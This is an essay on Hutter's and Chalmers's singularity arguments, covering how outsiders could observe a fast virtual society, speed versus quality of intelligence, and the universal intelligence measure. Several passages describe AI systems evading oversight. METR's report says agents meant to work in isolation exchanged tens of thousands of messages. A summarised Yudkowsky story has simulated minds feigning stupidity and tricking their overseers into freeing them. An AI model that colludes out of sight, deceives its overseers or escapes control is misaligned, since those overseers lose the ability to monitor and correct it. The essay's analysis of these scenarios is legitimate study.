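The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012) replied in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, we should infer that the singularity already exists and that we are doomed. As Chalmers reports the argument, superintelligent beings probably created us, and they will probably destroy us before we reach AI++ and become a threat to them.

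Chalmers has some sympathy for Bostrom's argument but not for Prinz's use of it. He thinks most simulations will probably run unobserved. Superintelligent scientists might start millions of universes at once, leave them running overnight and collect the statistics afterwards. If they could also stop anything from leaking out, they would have little to fear from what happened inside, so our future would not be in danger. This removes their motive for destroying us, but a simulation that runs overnight may still end in the morning. If the host simulated the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang in eight hours, its speed ratio would average about 15 trillion, and we could not find out by experiment how much time was left.

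## What people outside would notice

What outsiders would notice depends on where the extra computing power comes from. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter computes better and better until it reaches the best design physics allows, which Hutter calls computronium. In an outward explosion, the computers get no better but take up more and more matter. Hutter thinks outsiders would find an inward explosion interesting and an outward one dangerous. In both, he expects them to see thought speed up, and perhaps intelligence rise, but only up to a finite limit.

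### Losing touch with an inward explosion

Hutter expects outsiders to lose touch with the insiders in stages during an inward explosion. At first the two groups can still talk, if the insiders are willing to do so in slow motion. Later the outsiders can only record what happens and study it at a slower speed, falling further behind as they do. Eventually their recorders can't keep up either, and the outsiders can measure only coarse statistical properties, such as how much heat the computers give off.

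Conversation becomes awkward fairly soon, as the table shows.

| Speed ratio | Subjective time in one real day | How long a ten-second question lasts for an insider |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 100 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | nearly 3 hours |
| 1 million | about 2,700 years | nearly 4 months |
| 1 billion | about 2.7 million years | about 317 years |

People outside couldn't read everything the insiders wrote. If one insider writes a thousand words every subjective day, at a speed ratio of a million she writes a billion words every real day. A human who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 23 years to finish one real day's writing. The insiders would have to send summaries, and Hutter suggests that they might pass on information as fast as humans can digest it. He doesn't expect brain-computer interfaces to help for long, because a biological brain can take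 in only a limited amount of information. People could keep adding artificial parts to their brains, but those parts would end up doing nearly all the thinking, and the people would gradually turn into insiders.

Some of the insiders could stay at human speed to deal with us, so Hutter's conclusion that intelligent interaction soon becomes impossible seems too quick. Such an ambassador could hold an ordinary conversation, but 2,700 years would pass at home between one day's meeting and the next, so her colleagues would have to brief her constantly or replace her every morning. As long as they did this, the conversation would continue despite the difference in speed, until nobody could explain the insiders' ideas to a human at any speed.

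Replay has a similar problem. At a speed ratio of a million, a full day of watching a recording at normal speed covers less than a tenth of a second of real time. A million people, each watching a different subjective day, could keep up with one insider. Eight billion people watching around the clock could therefore keep up with 8,000, though each viewer would see only a small fraction of what happened.

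Storage is less of an obstacle than Hutter suggests. A video-quality record of what one insider sees and hears might take ten million bits per subjective second. At a speed ratio of a million, recording one insider for one real day would fill roughly 90 kilograms of present-day solid-state storage. But outsiders could instead save the complete state of the virtual world once a day, along with any random numbers and outside input. To look at a particular moment, they could rerun the program from the last state saved before it, which would require a fast computer.

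The time it takes to watch is a harder limit, though it matters less if the explosion is very fast. In the doubling series without construction delays, the first 40 doublings take only 80 subjective years. Someone who started young could watch one insider live through all of them at normal speed, although they would all have happened within the first four years of outside time. With the one-month construction delay, the insiders spend so much subjective time waiting that the record of the first 20 doublings alone is about 87,000 years long. Watching also helps only if humans can understand the insiders' thoughts when they are slowed down. Hutter thinks they could, if intelligence has a ceiling not far above ours.

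In the last stage, heat is almost the only evidence the outsiders have. According to a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer centre that uses one megawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits per second. This gives the outsiders an upper limit on the amount of ordinary computing inside (computers that avoid erasing bits could exceed it), but they can't tell what is being computed. They might even miss the explosion, because if new computers do a thousand times as much work per joule, the inhabitants can think a thousand times faster while the building uses the same megawatt and gives off the same heat.

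Hutter says the process might then look to outsiders like a black hole seen from a safe distance, more a physical phenomenon than a society. He doubts they would still connect it with intelligence. But people would have built the first of these computers and talked to the first inhabitants, and their descendants could read about it. Even descendants who had no idea what the insiders were doing would have good reason to think they were a society.

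### When the computers spread outward

An outward explosion would be much easier to notice. Hutter expects outsiders to have to compete with the computers for resources. Since they would be less intelligent than the insiders, they could probably only flee, but not for long, because the virtual world might expand at up to the speed of light. It would then destroy the outsiders or make them part of itself.

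People outside would probably notice rising land and electricity prices first. They might not have much time to respond after that. If the computers covered a thousandth of the world's land and doubled their area every month, they would cover all of it in ten months.

People outside could notice the expansion without recognizing intelligence in it, since an algal bloom also turns whatever it can reach into more of itself. But if the explosion is purely outward, they could talk with individual insiders at a normal pace for as long as humans survived. No single computer gets faster in such an explosion, so each insider may think no faster than the humans it meets.

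Inward and outward explosions would probably occur together. Hutter notes that computers are already becoming both faster and more numerous, and he expects the balance to depend on which is easier. An inward explosion stops when all the available matter has become computronium, and an outward one stops when no more matter is within reach. He also observes that people now explore virtual worlds more and new parts of the real one less, because the places left to explore are mainly the deep sea and space, which are expensive.

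Chalmers thought that even an inward explosion would probably have external effects, and that an outward explosion might at least begin with a brief period of interaction, or else with "sudden death". But he agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process.

Hutter's own scenario supports the point about external effects, because the insiders depend on real factories for new computers. As long as outsiders could get a sample of each new model, they could observe the speed explosion by measuring how fast each one runs. To find out whether intelligence was rising too, they would have to examine what the insiders did with those computers, and Hutter argues that they would find nothing they could recognise.

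### Why an efficient society might look like noise

Hutter's argument starts from the fact that maximally compressed information looks like random noise. Suppose an insider keeps a record of the weather in a town where it rains on one day in ten, writing 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. A thousand days take up a thousand digits, but most of them are zeros, so the record is easy to shorten. Claude Shannon's theory of information gives the average information per day as

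*S* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each kind of day. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, this comes to about 0.47 bits, so a good compression program can store the thousand days in about 470 digits. Those digits will contain about as many ones as zeros, in no apparent order. If they still had a pattern, a better program could use it to shorten them again. Once no patterns remain, nobody can tell the record from a series of coin tosses by looking at it.

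Hutter gives two reasons for the insiders to compress their information. Compression saves memory, and it also extracts regularities, which connects the argument with intelligence. An astronomer who discovers the law behind a table of planetary positions can throw away most of the table. The more regularities a society finds, the fewer it leaves in its records for an outsider to notice. Hutter therefore suggests, with a "maybe", that a society looks more and more like noise as it becomes more intelligent.

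Hutter adds that too much information can amount to none. In Jorge Luis Borges's story *The Library of Babel*, a library contains every possible book of a certain length, so it includes every truth that fits into a book, but also every falsehood and a vast amount of gibberish. Hutter says that such a library has zero information content, because a short program could print all of it. Finding a particular book requires an address about as long as the book.

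This is almost the opposite reason for failing to understand the insiders. A compressed file looks like noise because every digit matters, whereas the library is useless because nobody chose what went into it. An intelligent society would choose which books to write, so it is hard to see why intelligence should lead towards the library. Elsewhere in the same paper, Hutter says that producing one true statement after another, without any priorities, is not very intelligent.

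### Signals that look like heat

The compression argument has a counterpart in physics. Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, asked which kind of electromagnetic signal carries the most information for a given amount of energy. Shannon's formula has the same form as the formula for entropy in thermodynamics. So the most informative signal has the same statistics as radiation with the highest possible entropy for its energy, and physicists already knew what that was. It is black-body radiation, the glow that a perfectly absorbing object gives off because of its temperature. The average number of photons in a state of energy *ε* is

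1/(e^(*ε*/*T*) − 1)

where *T* is the temperature in units of energy.

To apply this to communication, they imagined a long tube with perfectly reflecting walls. Each possible arrangement of light in the tube stands for a different message. The sender chooses one, then opens one end of the tube and lets the light out towards the receiver. If some other signal from a source of the same size carried more information with the same energy, one could trap it in the tube by reversing time. The tube would then hold more information than the maximum, which is impossible, so no better signal exists.

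With a transmitter and a receiver of one square metre each, placed a metre apart, a one-watt signal could carry up to 1.61 × 10²¹ bits per second. By Lachmann and colleagues' formula, the signal would have an apparent temperature of about 86 kelvin, or −187°C. Someone who didn't know the code could not distinguish it from natural black-body radiation. They called this a thought experiment because they had found an upper limit but not a way to reach it.

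Even in theory, the disguise is often imperfect. Most receivers can measure the energy and timing of photons but not their exact direction or position. Lachmann and colleagues found that the best signal for these receivers has the spectrum of a black body in a one-dimensional world, which is easy to tell from an ordinary black-body spectrum. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) limits this result to the special case in which the receiver catches all the transmitted power through a single spatial channel.

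Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, objected that a perfect black body would itself look suspicious. They cite a search through the spectra of 789,593 stars that found only 17 resembling a perfect black body to within about 1 per cent. A real sender would also avoid frequencies that gas between the stars absorbs, leaving gaps with unnaturally sharp edges. And the sender would have little reason to spread a message across the whole spectrum, because a narrow-band laser already provides about 10¹⁰ distinguishable combinations of frequency and timing. Spreading the signal would help only if far more photons than that were arriving.

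A virtual society would probably stop short of perfect compression too, because the last few per cent of efficiency may not be worth the effort. Even if compression were perfect, outsiders could learn something from the pattern of activity. Someone who taps a cable full of encrypted video calls, for example, sees only what look like random digits but can still tell when people call and for how long.

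### Reading what the insiders leave behind

A compressed file is useless without a program to expand it, but the insiders need that program to read their own files, so it must exist somewhere in the virtual world. The outsiders can copy the complete state of that world, which gives them both the files and the program, whereas someone who picks up a signal from space has only the message. The program might still be very hard to find. An insider's notes might also make sense only to someone with her education, in which case decoding them would take her whole mind. The outsiders could then run a copy of her at human speed and ask her what the notes mean.

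The insiders also can't compress everything they are using. Changing one entry in a perfectly compressed diary would generally mean rewriting much of the rest, and one wrong digit could make whole pages unreadable. Computers deal with such problems by keeping indexes, spare copies and extra digits that reveal errors, all of which leave patterns. If the insiders have plenty of computing speed but little memory, they may compress more than we do, so their archives might look like noise, but the memory they were using probably wouldn't.

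Someone who owns the program has a very short description of a sealed world's enormously long history, because the program, the starting state and the number of steps together determine everything that happens. Even if the world runs for a quadrillion steps, writing down that number takes only about 50 binary digits. A series of coin tosses has no such short description, so to the program's owner the history is not noise. This doesn't mean that outsiders who have the program can understand the history. The digits of π also look random, and knowing a program that prints them doesn't reveal any meaning in them. Outsiders may well find the insiders incomprehensible, but the lag and the difference in intelligence are better reasons to think so than the noise argument, which isn't a good one.

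Investigators have already had trouble reading the records of a much smaller and simpler population of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a security test in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but within about five days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying this record and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Single messages were hard to interpret without a lot of context. One was just a task name and a request for ideas,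 joined by underscores. The agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps, METR thought, because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. Even so, the investigators could reconstruct the main events and work out who had written what. Their experience suggests that outsiders may have to rely on machines to read the record well before it looks like noise. Hutter's case is far more extreme, since the agents METR studied ran for days, wrote mostly in recognisable English, and did not design new generations of themselves or live in a world thousands of times faster than ours.

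### Checking answers without following the work

Outsiders can recognise some kinds of success without understanding how the insiders achieved it. For example, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer take a 600-digit product of two large primes and find those primes in a reasonable time. If the insiders return the primes, a human can check the answer in a moment by multiplying them. A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, even if no human could have found it or can see why it works. Engineers can build a machine from the insiders' design and test whether it works as promised. Outsiders can also wait to see whether the insiders' predictions come true.

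Outsiders could give the insiders a new batch of hard problems every year, like the test the insiders could set themselves. They would have to keep the problems secret until the test, since the insiders might prepare. Because the outsiders own the computers, they could count the computing steps the insiders used and tell whether they had found better methods or were just running faster. Hutter is probably right that outsiders would soon be unable to follow the insiders' thinking, but they could still collect evidence that it was getting better.

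Outsiders can set only problems they can state and use only answers they can check. Once the insiders solve all such problems easily, further progress would not raise their scores. The best insights might also concern questions no human had thought to ask. So outsiders might see intelligence rise well above the human level, but then be unable to tell from the tests whether it had stopped rising or gone far beyond what they could measure. No test could show that intelligence had become infinite, because each result covers only a finite number of problems.

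### The same gap from the fast side

All of this requires the insiders to cooperate. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the insiders are humans, and they don't cooperate. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one every second, in a pattern that encodes a message. People can decode it because it is highly redundant. For instance, the second group of 32 signals matches the first in all but seven places. A perfectly compressed message would have looked like random flickering. The humans work out that they are living in a simulation, and that the aliens running it are slow and not very intelligent.

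The message arrives as a series of pictures, ten years apart, so physicists have a decade to argue about each one. The whole story covers half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, a speed ratio of about 60 billion. For the aliens, the pictures are therefore about five thousandths of a second apart.

The humans pretend to be stupid. They learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and eventually trick one of them into mixing vials that arrive by post, which starts the production of tiny machines in the aliens' world. The aliens never suspect anything. The external effects Chalmers describes do occur, but too late to warn the aliens.

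The story is fiction and isn't evidence of what insiders would do, but it shows why owning the computers might not be enough. The aliens could have saved a copy of the simulation and searched it for signs of a plot, but they had only three days to study half a billion years of history.

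## Faster thinking and better thinking

Outsiders who count computing steps can tell whether the insiders have found better methods or are only running on faster computers. Chalmers assumes that only better methods would make them more intelligent. That seems right for a clerk who learns to type faster, but less obvious for a chess player whose brain runs at ten times the usual speed. She can consider ten times as many positions as other players in the same ten minutes, so she plays better moves, and nobody watching the board could tell that speed is the reason.

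### A dog with a thousand years to think

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a mind like ours but faster "weak superhumanity". He thought even this would be dangerous. His example was a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. Four of those years would be about two minutes for the captors.

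He used "strong superhumanity" to mean something more than faster thinking. He found it hard to say what, so he asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no, although he added that a cleverly rewired dog might be different. Hutter agrees that speed doesn't explain the difference in intelligence between species. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, even if we can't pinpoint why.

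Vinge's example shows that speed is not enough for every mind, but it is weaker evidence about minds like ours. Each generation of dogs starts more or less where the last one started. Humans have gone from the first farms to computers with much the same brains, because they could build on what earlier people had worked out. A society of fast humans would keep that advantage. A person with enough time and paper can also carry out any computer program by hand, including one more intelligent than she is, which a dog could not do however much time it had. At one operation per second, she would need more than 300 million years to do what an advanced AI processor does in a second, but a fast enough person in the virtual world could manage it. Somebody would have to write the program first, and because she wouldn't have to understand it, one might say that the intelligence belongs to the program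 and not to her.

Vinge doubted that even a human mind could use unlimited time. If its capacity never grew, he thought, it would start repeating itself within a few thousand years. At a speed ratio of a million, that is only a day or two of outside time.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best on work they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, but isn't necessarily faster at what we can do. To an outsider, Hutter's accelerated insiders would be speed superintelligences, and his growing population might be a collective one. Chalmers's argument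 is about quality superintelligence.

The guide adds that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. It isn't clear what multiplying the *quality* of a mind by ten would mean. Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually produce the others, so all three could accomplish the same things. But a fast mind could do this only if it were already good enough to design a better one, and speeding up a dog's mind would not make it good enough.

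### Speeding up the agent, its world or both

To distinguish faster thinking from better thinking, Hutter imagines an agent interacting with an environment. If both speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each action and can make better-informed decisions, provided it has enough spare computing power to process that information. Hutter compares this to getting more done when your colleagues respond faster. If only the agent speeds up, it receives less new information per unit of its own time but can think more about what it has observed. Hutter thinks this makes the agent more reflective, and that reflection is a key part of intelligence.

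He expects both advantages to reach a limit. An agent with limited computing power can usefully search only a limited amount of information, even with instant access to all of it. He thinks there may also be a limit to how much an agent can do by thinking about limited information, though he finds this much less clear.

The effect of extra speed depends on who sets the pace. Suppose a player examines 1,000 positions per second, and her opponent always waits for her to move. If she becomes 100 times as fast, she can examine a million positions in ten seconds. At her old speed, this would have taken about 17 minutes, and her opponent would have waited. The extra speed lets her finish sooner, but it doesn't let her find any move she couldn't have found before.

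Now suppose that the opponent doesn't wait. He moves every ten seconds, and she can reply whenever she likes.

| What becomes 100 times as fast | How often she replies | Opponent's moves per reply | Positions examined per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Every 10 seconds | 1 | 10,000 |
| Both players | Every 0.1 seconds | 1 | 10,000 |
| Only she | Every 10 seconds | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Only she | Every second | 0.1 | 100,000 |
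| Only she | Every 0.1 seconds | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Only her opponent | Every 10 seconds | 100 | 10,000 |
| Only her opponent | Every second | 10 | 1,000 |
| Only her opponent | Every 0.1 seconds | 1 | 100 |

If she alone speeds up and replies once a second, her decisions become more thoughtful but less informed, as Hutter says. If her opponent alone speeds up and she replies at the same pace, her decisions become more informed but less thoughtful. She can trade thoughtfulness for information, or the reverse, by changing how often she replies. But Hutter's example of the colleagues leaves out that a faster opponent acts on his own, while colleagues who answer faster give you information and then wait for you to use it. By the time she has seen 100 of her opponent's moves, she knows a lot about how he plays but has probably lost the game.

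Researchers now run much the same comparison on language models. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) covers games that pause while a model responds, run live or run faster than usual. It reports that when the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than a faster decision model called Jev in five of six types of game. But GPT-6.1-sol takes about 19 seconds per response, so in a live game the position would be out of date by the time its answer arrived. The researchers therefore looked for ways to let a slow model's reasoning improve a fast model's decisions without holding up the game. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes a similar system, AgileThinker, which combines quick reactions with slower planning. As tasks became harder and time pressure increased, it consistently beat agents that relied on only one of the two.

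Agents apparently also have to learn to use time well. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) attributes the poor performance of current agents, even in simple real-time environments, to training in environments that wait for them to act. It proposes training them in slow real-time environments and gradually increasing the pace. An insider has presumably also learned how long she can think before she has to act. What she learned would still be useful after a uniform speed-up, but if only her surroundings sped up, she would have to relearn it.

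Pausing the environment doesn't give an agent an ability it lacks. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, solved only 29.8 per cent of the real-time tasks even when the environment paused for it. Pausing also raised its pass rate from 20.4 to 31.4 per cent on tasks that involved changing scenes but didn't require quick action. The researchers concluded that reasoning about change was a separate difficulty from responding slowly.

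### Two programs with the same outputs

Hutter asks whether one program is more intelligent than another if it gives the same output for every input but runs faster.

If speed doesn't count toward intelligence because only outputs matter, some impractically slow programs are extremely intelligent. A short program can play chess perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game. It would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move, but ignoring time, it is a better player than any grandmaster. If speed does count, moving a program to a faster computer can make it more intelligent, which Chalmers rules out. His definition of intelligence by physical outputs doesn't settle whether speed counts, because one could treat the time at which an output appears as part of the output.

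Suppose two programs on the same computer add up the whole numbers from 1 to a million. One adds them one at a time, which takes about a million steps. The other multiplies 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halves the result. Both get 500,000,500,000, but most people would call the second method more intelligent, because whoever wrote it noticed a regularity that makes nearly all the work unnecessary. Saving steps isn't always a sign of insight, however. A program that looks up the answer in a stored table may be faster still, though the table needs more space for every additional answer, while the formula stays the same length.

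Hutter connects the puzzle with the history of AI. If progress has come mainly from faster hardware, if speed has nothing to do with intelligence, and if humans are "truly" intelligent, then machines with general human-level intelligence may still be far off. He admits that this argument depends on many assumptions. The assumption that speed has nothing to do with intelligence is doubtful for systems that learn, because a faster computer can train a larger network on more examples. That network is a different program with different outputs, and it may keep its advantage when it later runs on a slow machine.

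### The Manhattan Project in one second

In a later reply to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, Chalmers described a being that is hard to reconcile with his own stipulation. McDermott had argued that no method of improving intelligence can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that even if we are already close to the limits of better algorithms, speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++. His example was a being that achieves as much in one second as the Manhattan Project achieved in five years with hundreds of geniuses. He puts it many levels beyond us, at least as far as a human is beyond a dog, if not as far as a human is beyond a mouse.

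Five years contain about 158 million seconds. If "hundreds" means 300, the being does as much thinking in its one second as 47 billion geniuses would do in a second at human speed. Only its thinking would be that fast, since experiments and factories take real time. The being would be far more powerful than we are, and its advantage over us may be as large as ours over dogs, but it is a different kind of advantage. If we recorded its second of thought and played it back over five years, we would see something like a large research project, and a physicist could follow any part of it. A dog could not follow the original Manhattan Project at any speed.

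Robin Hanson thought Hutter's paper was the best response to Chalmers other than his own. In his blog post *Hutter on Singularity* (2012), he described Hutter as unsure whether anything can be much more intelligent than a human, rather than just faster, but sure that there is plenty of room for improvement overall. This makes Hutter sound a little more sceptical than he is, because Hutter doubts that humans are close to an upper limit, though he can't rule it out. If they were, Chalmers's being would show how much speed and numbers could still achieve.

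Chalmers grants that the example makes it hard to distinguish gains in speed from gains in intelligence. He proposes that we separate gains in speed from gains in algorithms, which he thinks we can do reasonably well, and then stipulate which of them count as gains in intelligence.

A simple formula shows where this works. Let *r* be the number of steps a computer performs per second and *T* the number of seconds available for a decision. Let *a* be the efficiency of the algorithm, so that doubling *a* gets twice as much out of every step. The amount of useful thinking behind the decision is then

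*E* = *a* × *r* × *T*

Doubling any of the three doubles *E*, so someone who sees only the decisions can't tell which one changed, but someone with access to the computer can measure *r* and *T* directly and compare algorithms by how many steps they need for the same result. Chalmers's separation is therefore possible in principle, at least for algorithms that only save steps.

Other algorithms find answers that the old one would never find, however long it ran. If an agent's decisions stop improving beyond a certain value of *E*, making it faster no longer helps, and it needs a different algorithm. Vinge's dog is presumably in this position. However we define "intelligence", we have to find out by experiment how far extra thinking improves decisions.

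### How much extra thinking improves a decision

Many AI programs use anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment with a usable answer but find better answers if they keep running. A route planner might begin with any route to the destination and then look for shortcuts. Hutter says that with unlimited computing, some of these algorithms find the best answer to simple, well-defined problems, usually in search and planning, but in more realistic situations, usually involving learning, they stop improving before they reach the best answer. The only algorithm he names that can make the best decision in any situation is AIXI, which needs infinite computing power.

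In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how searching more before each move affects a player's strength at Hex. In this game, players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They learned by playing against themselves with AlphaZero, an algorithm that uses a network to guide its search through possible moves. Jones then took players trained for the largest board and varied how many positions they searched before each move, from 1 to 512. Their strength followed an S-shaped curve, with extra search making little difference at first, then a large difference, then little again.

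Jones also found that ten times as much computing during training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play. A player with a better network can therefore be as strong as one with more time to think, and their results alone wouldn't show which was which. This exchange has a limit, because a player must search at least one position. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fits a curve to Jones's results for one small network, in which only the amount of search during play varied. The curve accurately predicted the strength of players that searched further.

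On the steep part of the training curve, a player trained with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Combined with the exchange rate, this suggests that doubling the search during play would have a similar effect. Jones noticed that a very simple game gives the same odds. Each player draws one random number for each unit of computing, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. Playing Hex may amount to picking the best of a pool of strategies, with more computing providing a larger pool, but Jones cautioned that the match might be a coincidence.

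In the simple game, someone with 1,000 times as many draws wins about 999 games in 1,000, so speed alone can look like overwhelming skill. Yet each doubling adds only about the same amount of ability as the one before. If research worked like this, and insiders used every doubling of speed to think twice as hard about each problem, their ability would rise by equal amounts. In the undelayed doubling series, each gain would take two subjective years, so progress would be steady by their own clocks. Hex also has a ceiling, perfect play, which Jones's best players reached even on the largest board.

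Language models provide more recent evidence. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so researchers can measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) covers 19 models. Accuracy rose quickly as computing per question grew exponentially, then levelled off at a point that depended on the task. It levelled off below 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per question on GSM8K and MATH500, two sets of relatively easy mathematics problems, and at far more on AIME25's competition problems and GPQA's difficult science questions. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), researchers varied the thinking budget from 256 to 4,096 tokens and compared the results with a limit of 10,000. On the same two easier sets, the gains had levelled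 off by 256 tokens.

Models sometimes give worse answers when they think longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found diminishing returns as the thinking budget grew, and that longer reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers. This doesn't prove that the extra thinking caused the errors, since models may think longest when they are least sure. A survey, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), describes the same pattern on easy problems, where accuracy rises with the number of tokens, peaks, and then falls as the model second-guesses itself. It also reports that forcing models to reason more briefly raised accuracy by 34.5 per cent on some tasks, which is better evidence that length itself can reduce accuracy.

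The kind of thinking matters too. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) examines how a model's prediction of the next token changes from layer to layer. Sometimes the prediction settles in the early layers, and sometimes it keeps changing through the deeper ones. On four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, the share of tokens whose predictions kept changing into the deeper layers correlated strongly with accuracy. Running the same model on a faster computer would produce its tokens sooner without changing that share.

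None of these results sets a general limit on what extra thinking can achieve. A model that already gets nearly every easy question right has little left to gain, and gains on harder questions level off later. When they level off also depends on the model, since one with better training may make good use of time that another would waste. But the results are evidence against treating speed as a dependable substitute for quality. An insider with a million times as long to think about each decision might solve problems she couldn't solve before, or she might abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

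### Intelligence tests with a clock

Anyone measuring intelligence has to decide how to treat time. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an "anytime" test for humans, animals and machines. An examiner could stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran. According to New Atlas, the test was meant to work for subjects of any intelligence and any speed.

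Gavane (2014), in *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence*, lets the environment change at any step of the agent's computation. An agent that takes too long may make a decision that no longer fits the situation, so its computing time affects its score. The universal intelligence measure that Hutter devised with Shane Legg scores an agent's performance across all computable environments, regardless of how long the agent takes to think. Hutter's two programs with identical outputs would therefore get the same score on his own measure, while Gavane's could give the faster one a higher score.

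*Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses a compromise called a token clock. The environment advances by a fixed amount for every token the model generates, however quickly the hardware produces it. Long deliberation still uses up time in the environment, but a faster computer brings no advantage, which is close to the separation that Chalmers wanted. The separation isn't perfect, because a large model does more computing per token than a small one, but the clock advances by the same amount for both.

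## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Chess players can't improve forever, because nobody can do better than perfect play. Hutter asks whether the same is true of intelligence in general. On the universal intelligence measure, every agent's score lies between 0 and 1, and AIXI has the highest score any agent could get. Hutter remarks that this limit, taken at face value, would make an intelligence explosion impossible. He rightly doesn't read it that way, given the details of the measure.

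### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they let the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent answers with an action, and so on. They write the agent's score with the Greek letter upsilon:

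Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*.

Here *π* is the agent, defined as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of earlier turns. How the agent arrives at its actions makes no difference. An environment *μ* is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The set *E* contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on one particular universal computer, called the reference machine.

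In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. To keep the total reward within the limit, let a correct guess be worth 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head has an expected reward of 1/2, and an agent that picks 0, 1 or 2 at random has an expected reward of 1/3. No agent, however intelligent, can expect more than 1/2, because nobody can predict fair coins.

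The factor 2^(−*K*) gives simpler environments more weight, and each additional bit of program halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the first four numbers equally well and gives 58 next.

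The measure ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores very low. An agent that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations does better, but it fails in an environment that rewards it for alternating between two actions, because the table doesn't record its last action. An agent with a slightly longer memory succeeds there. In an environment that works like a playground slide, both agents usually stay at the bottom, where resting brings a small reward immediately and climbing brings none until the ride down. Over two turns, climbing earns more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent has to plan two rewards ahead to prefer it. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks below even the agent that keeps the table, because it can only play chess.

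### Why there is a highest score

The weights can't add up to more than 1. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so a series of coin tosses, read as ones and zeros, can begin with at most one of them. The chance that it begins with a particular program of *K* bits is 2^(−*K*), and the chances of mutually exclusive events never add up to more than 1. Since the expected reward in each environment is also at most 1, the score can't exceed 1 either. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, add that no agent can score exactly 1 or exactly 0, because one environment gives no reward whatever the agent does and another always gives the maximum.

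A bounded scale doesn't have to have a best agent, but this one has AIXI, which is the most intelligent agent more or less by construction. AIXI chooses its actions using the same weights as the measure, and updates them as it learns which environments fit what it has seen. No other agent can do better when performance is averaged over all environments using the measure's weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves more generally that an agent has maximal intelligence exactly when it makes the best possible decisions given the chosen weights. The paper calls this unsurprising, because the measure is an average over the same weights.

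No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest description of an environment, one has to rule out all the shorter programs. Some of those run for a very long time without finishing, and there is no general method for identifying which will never finish.

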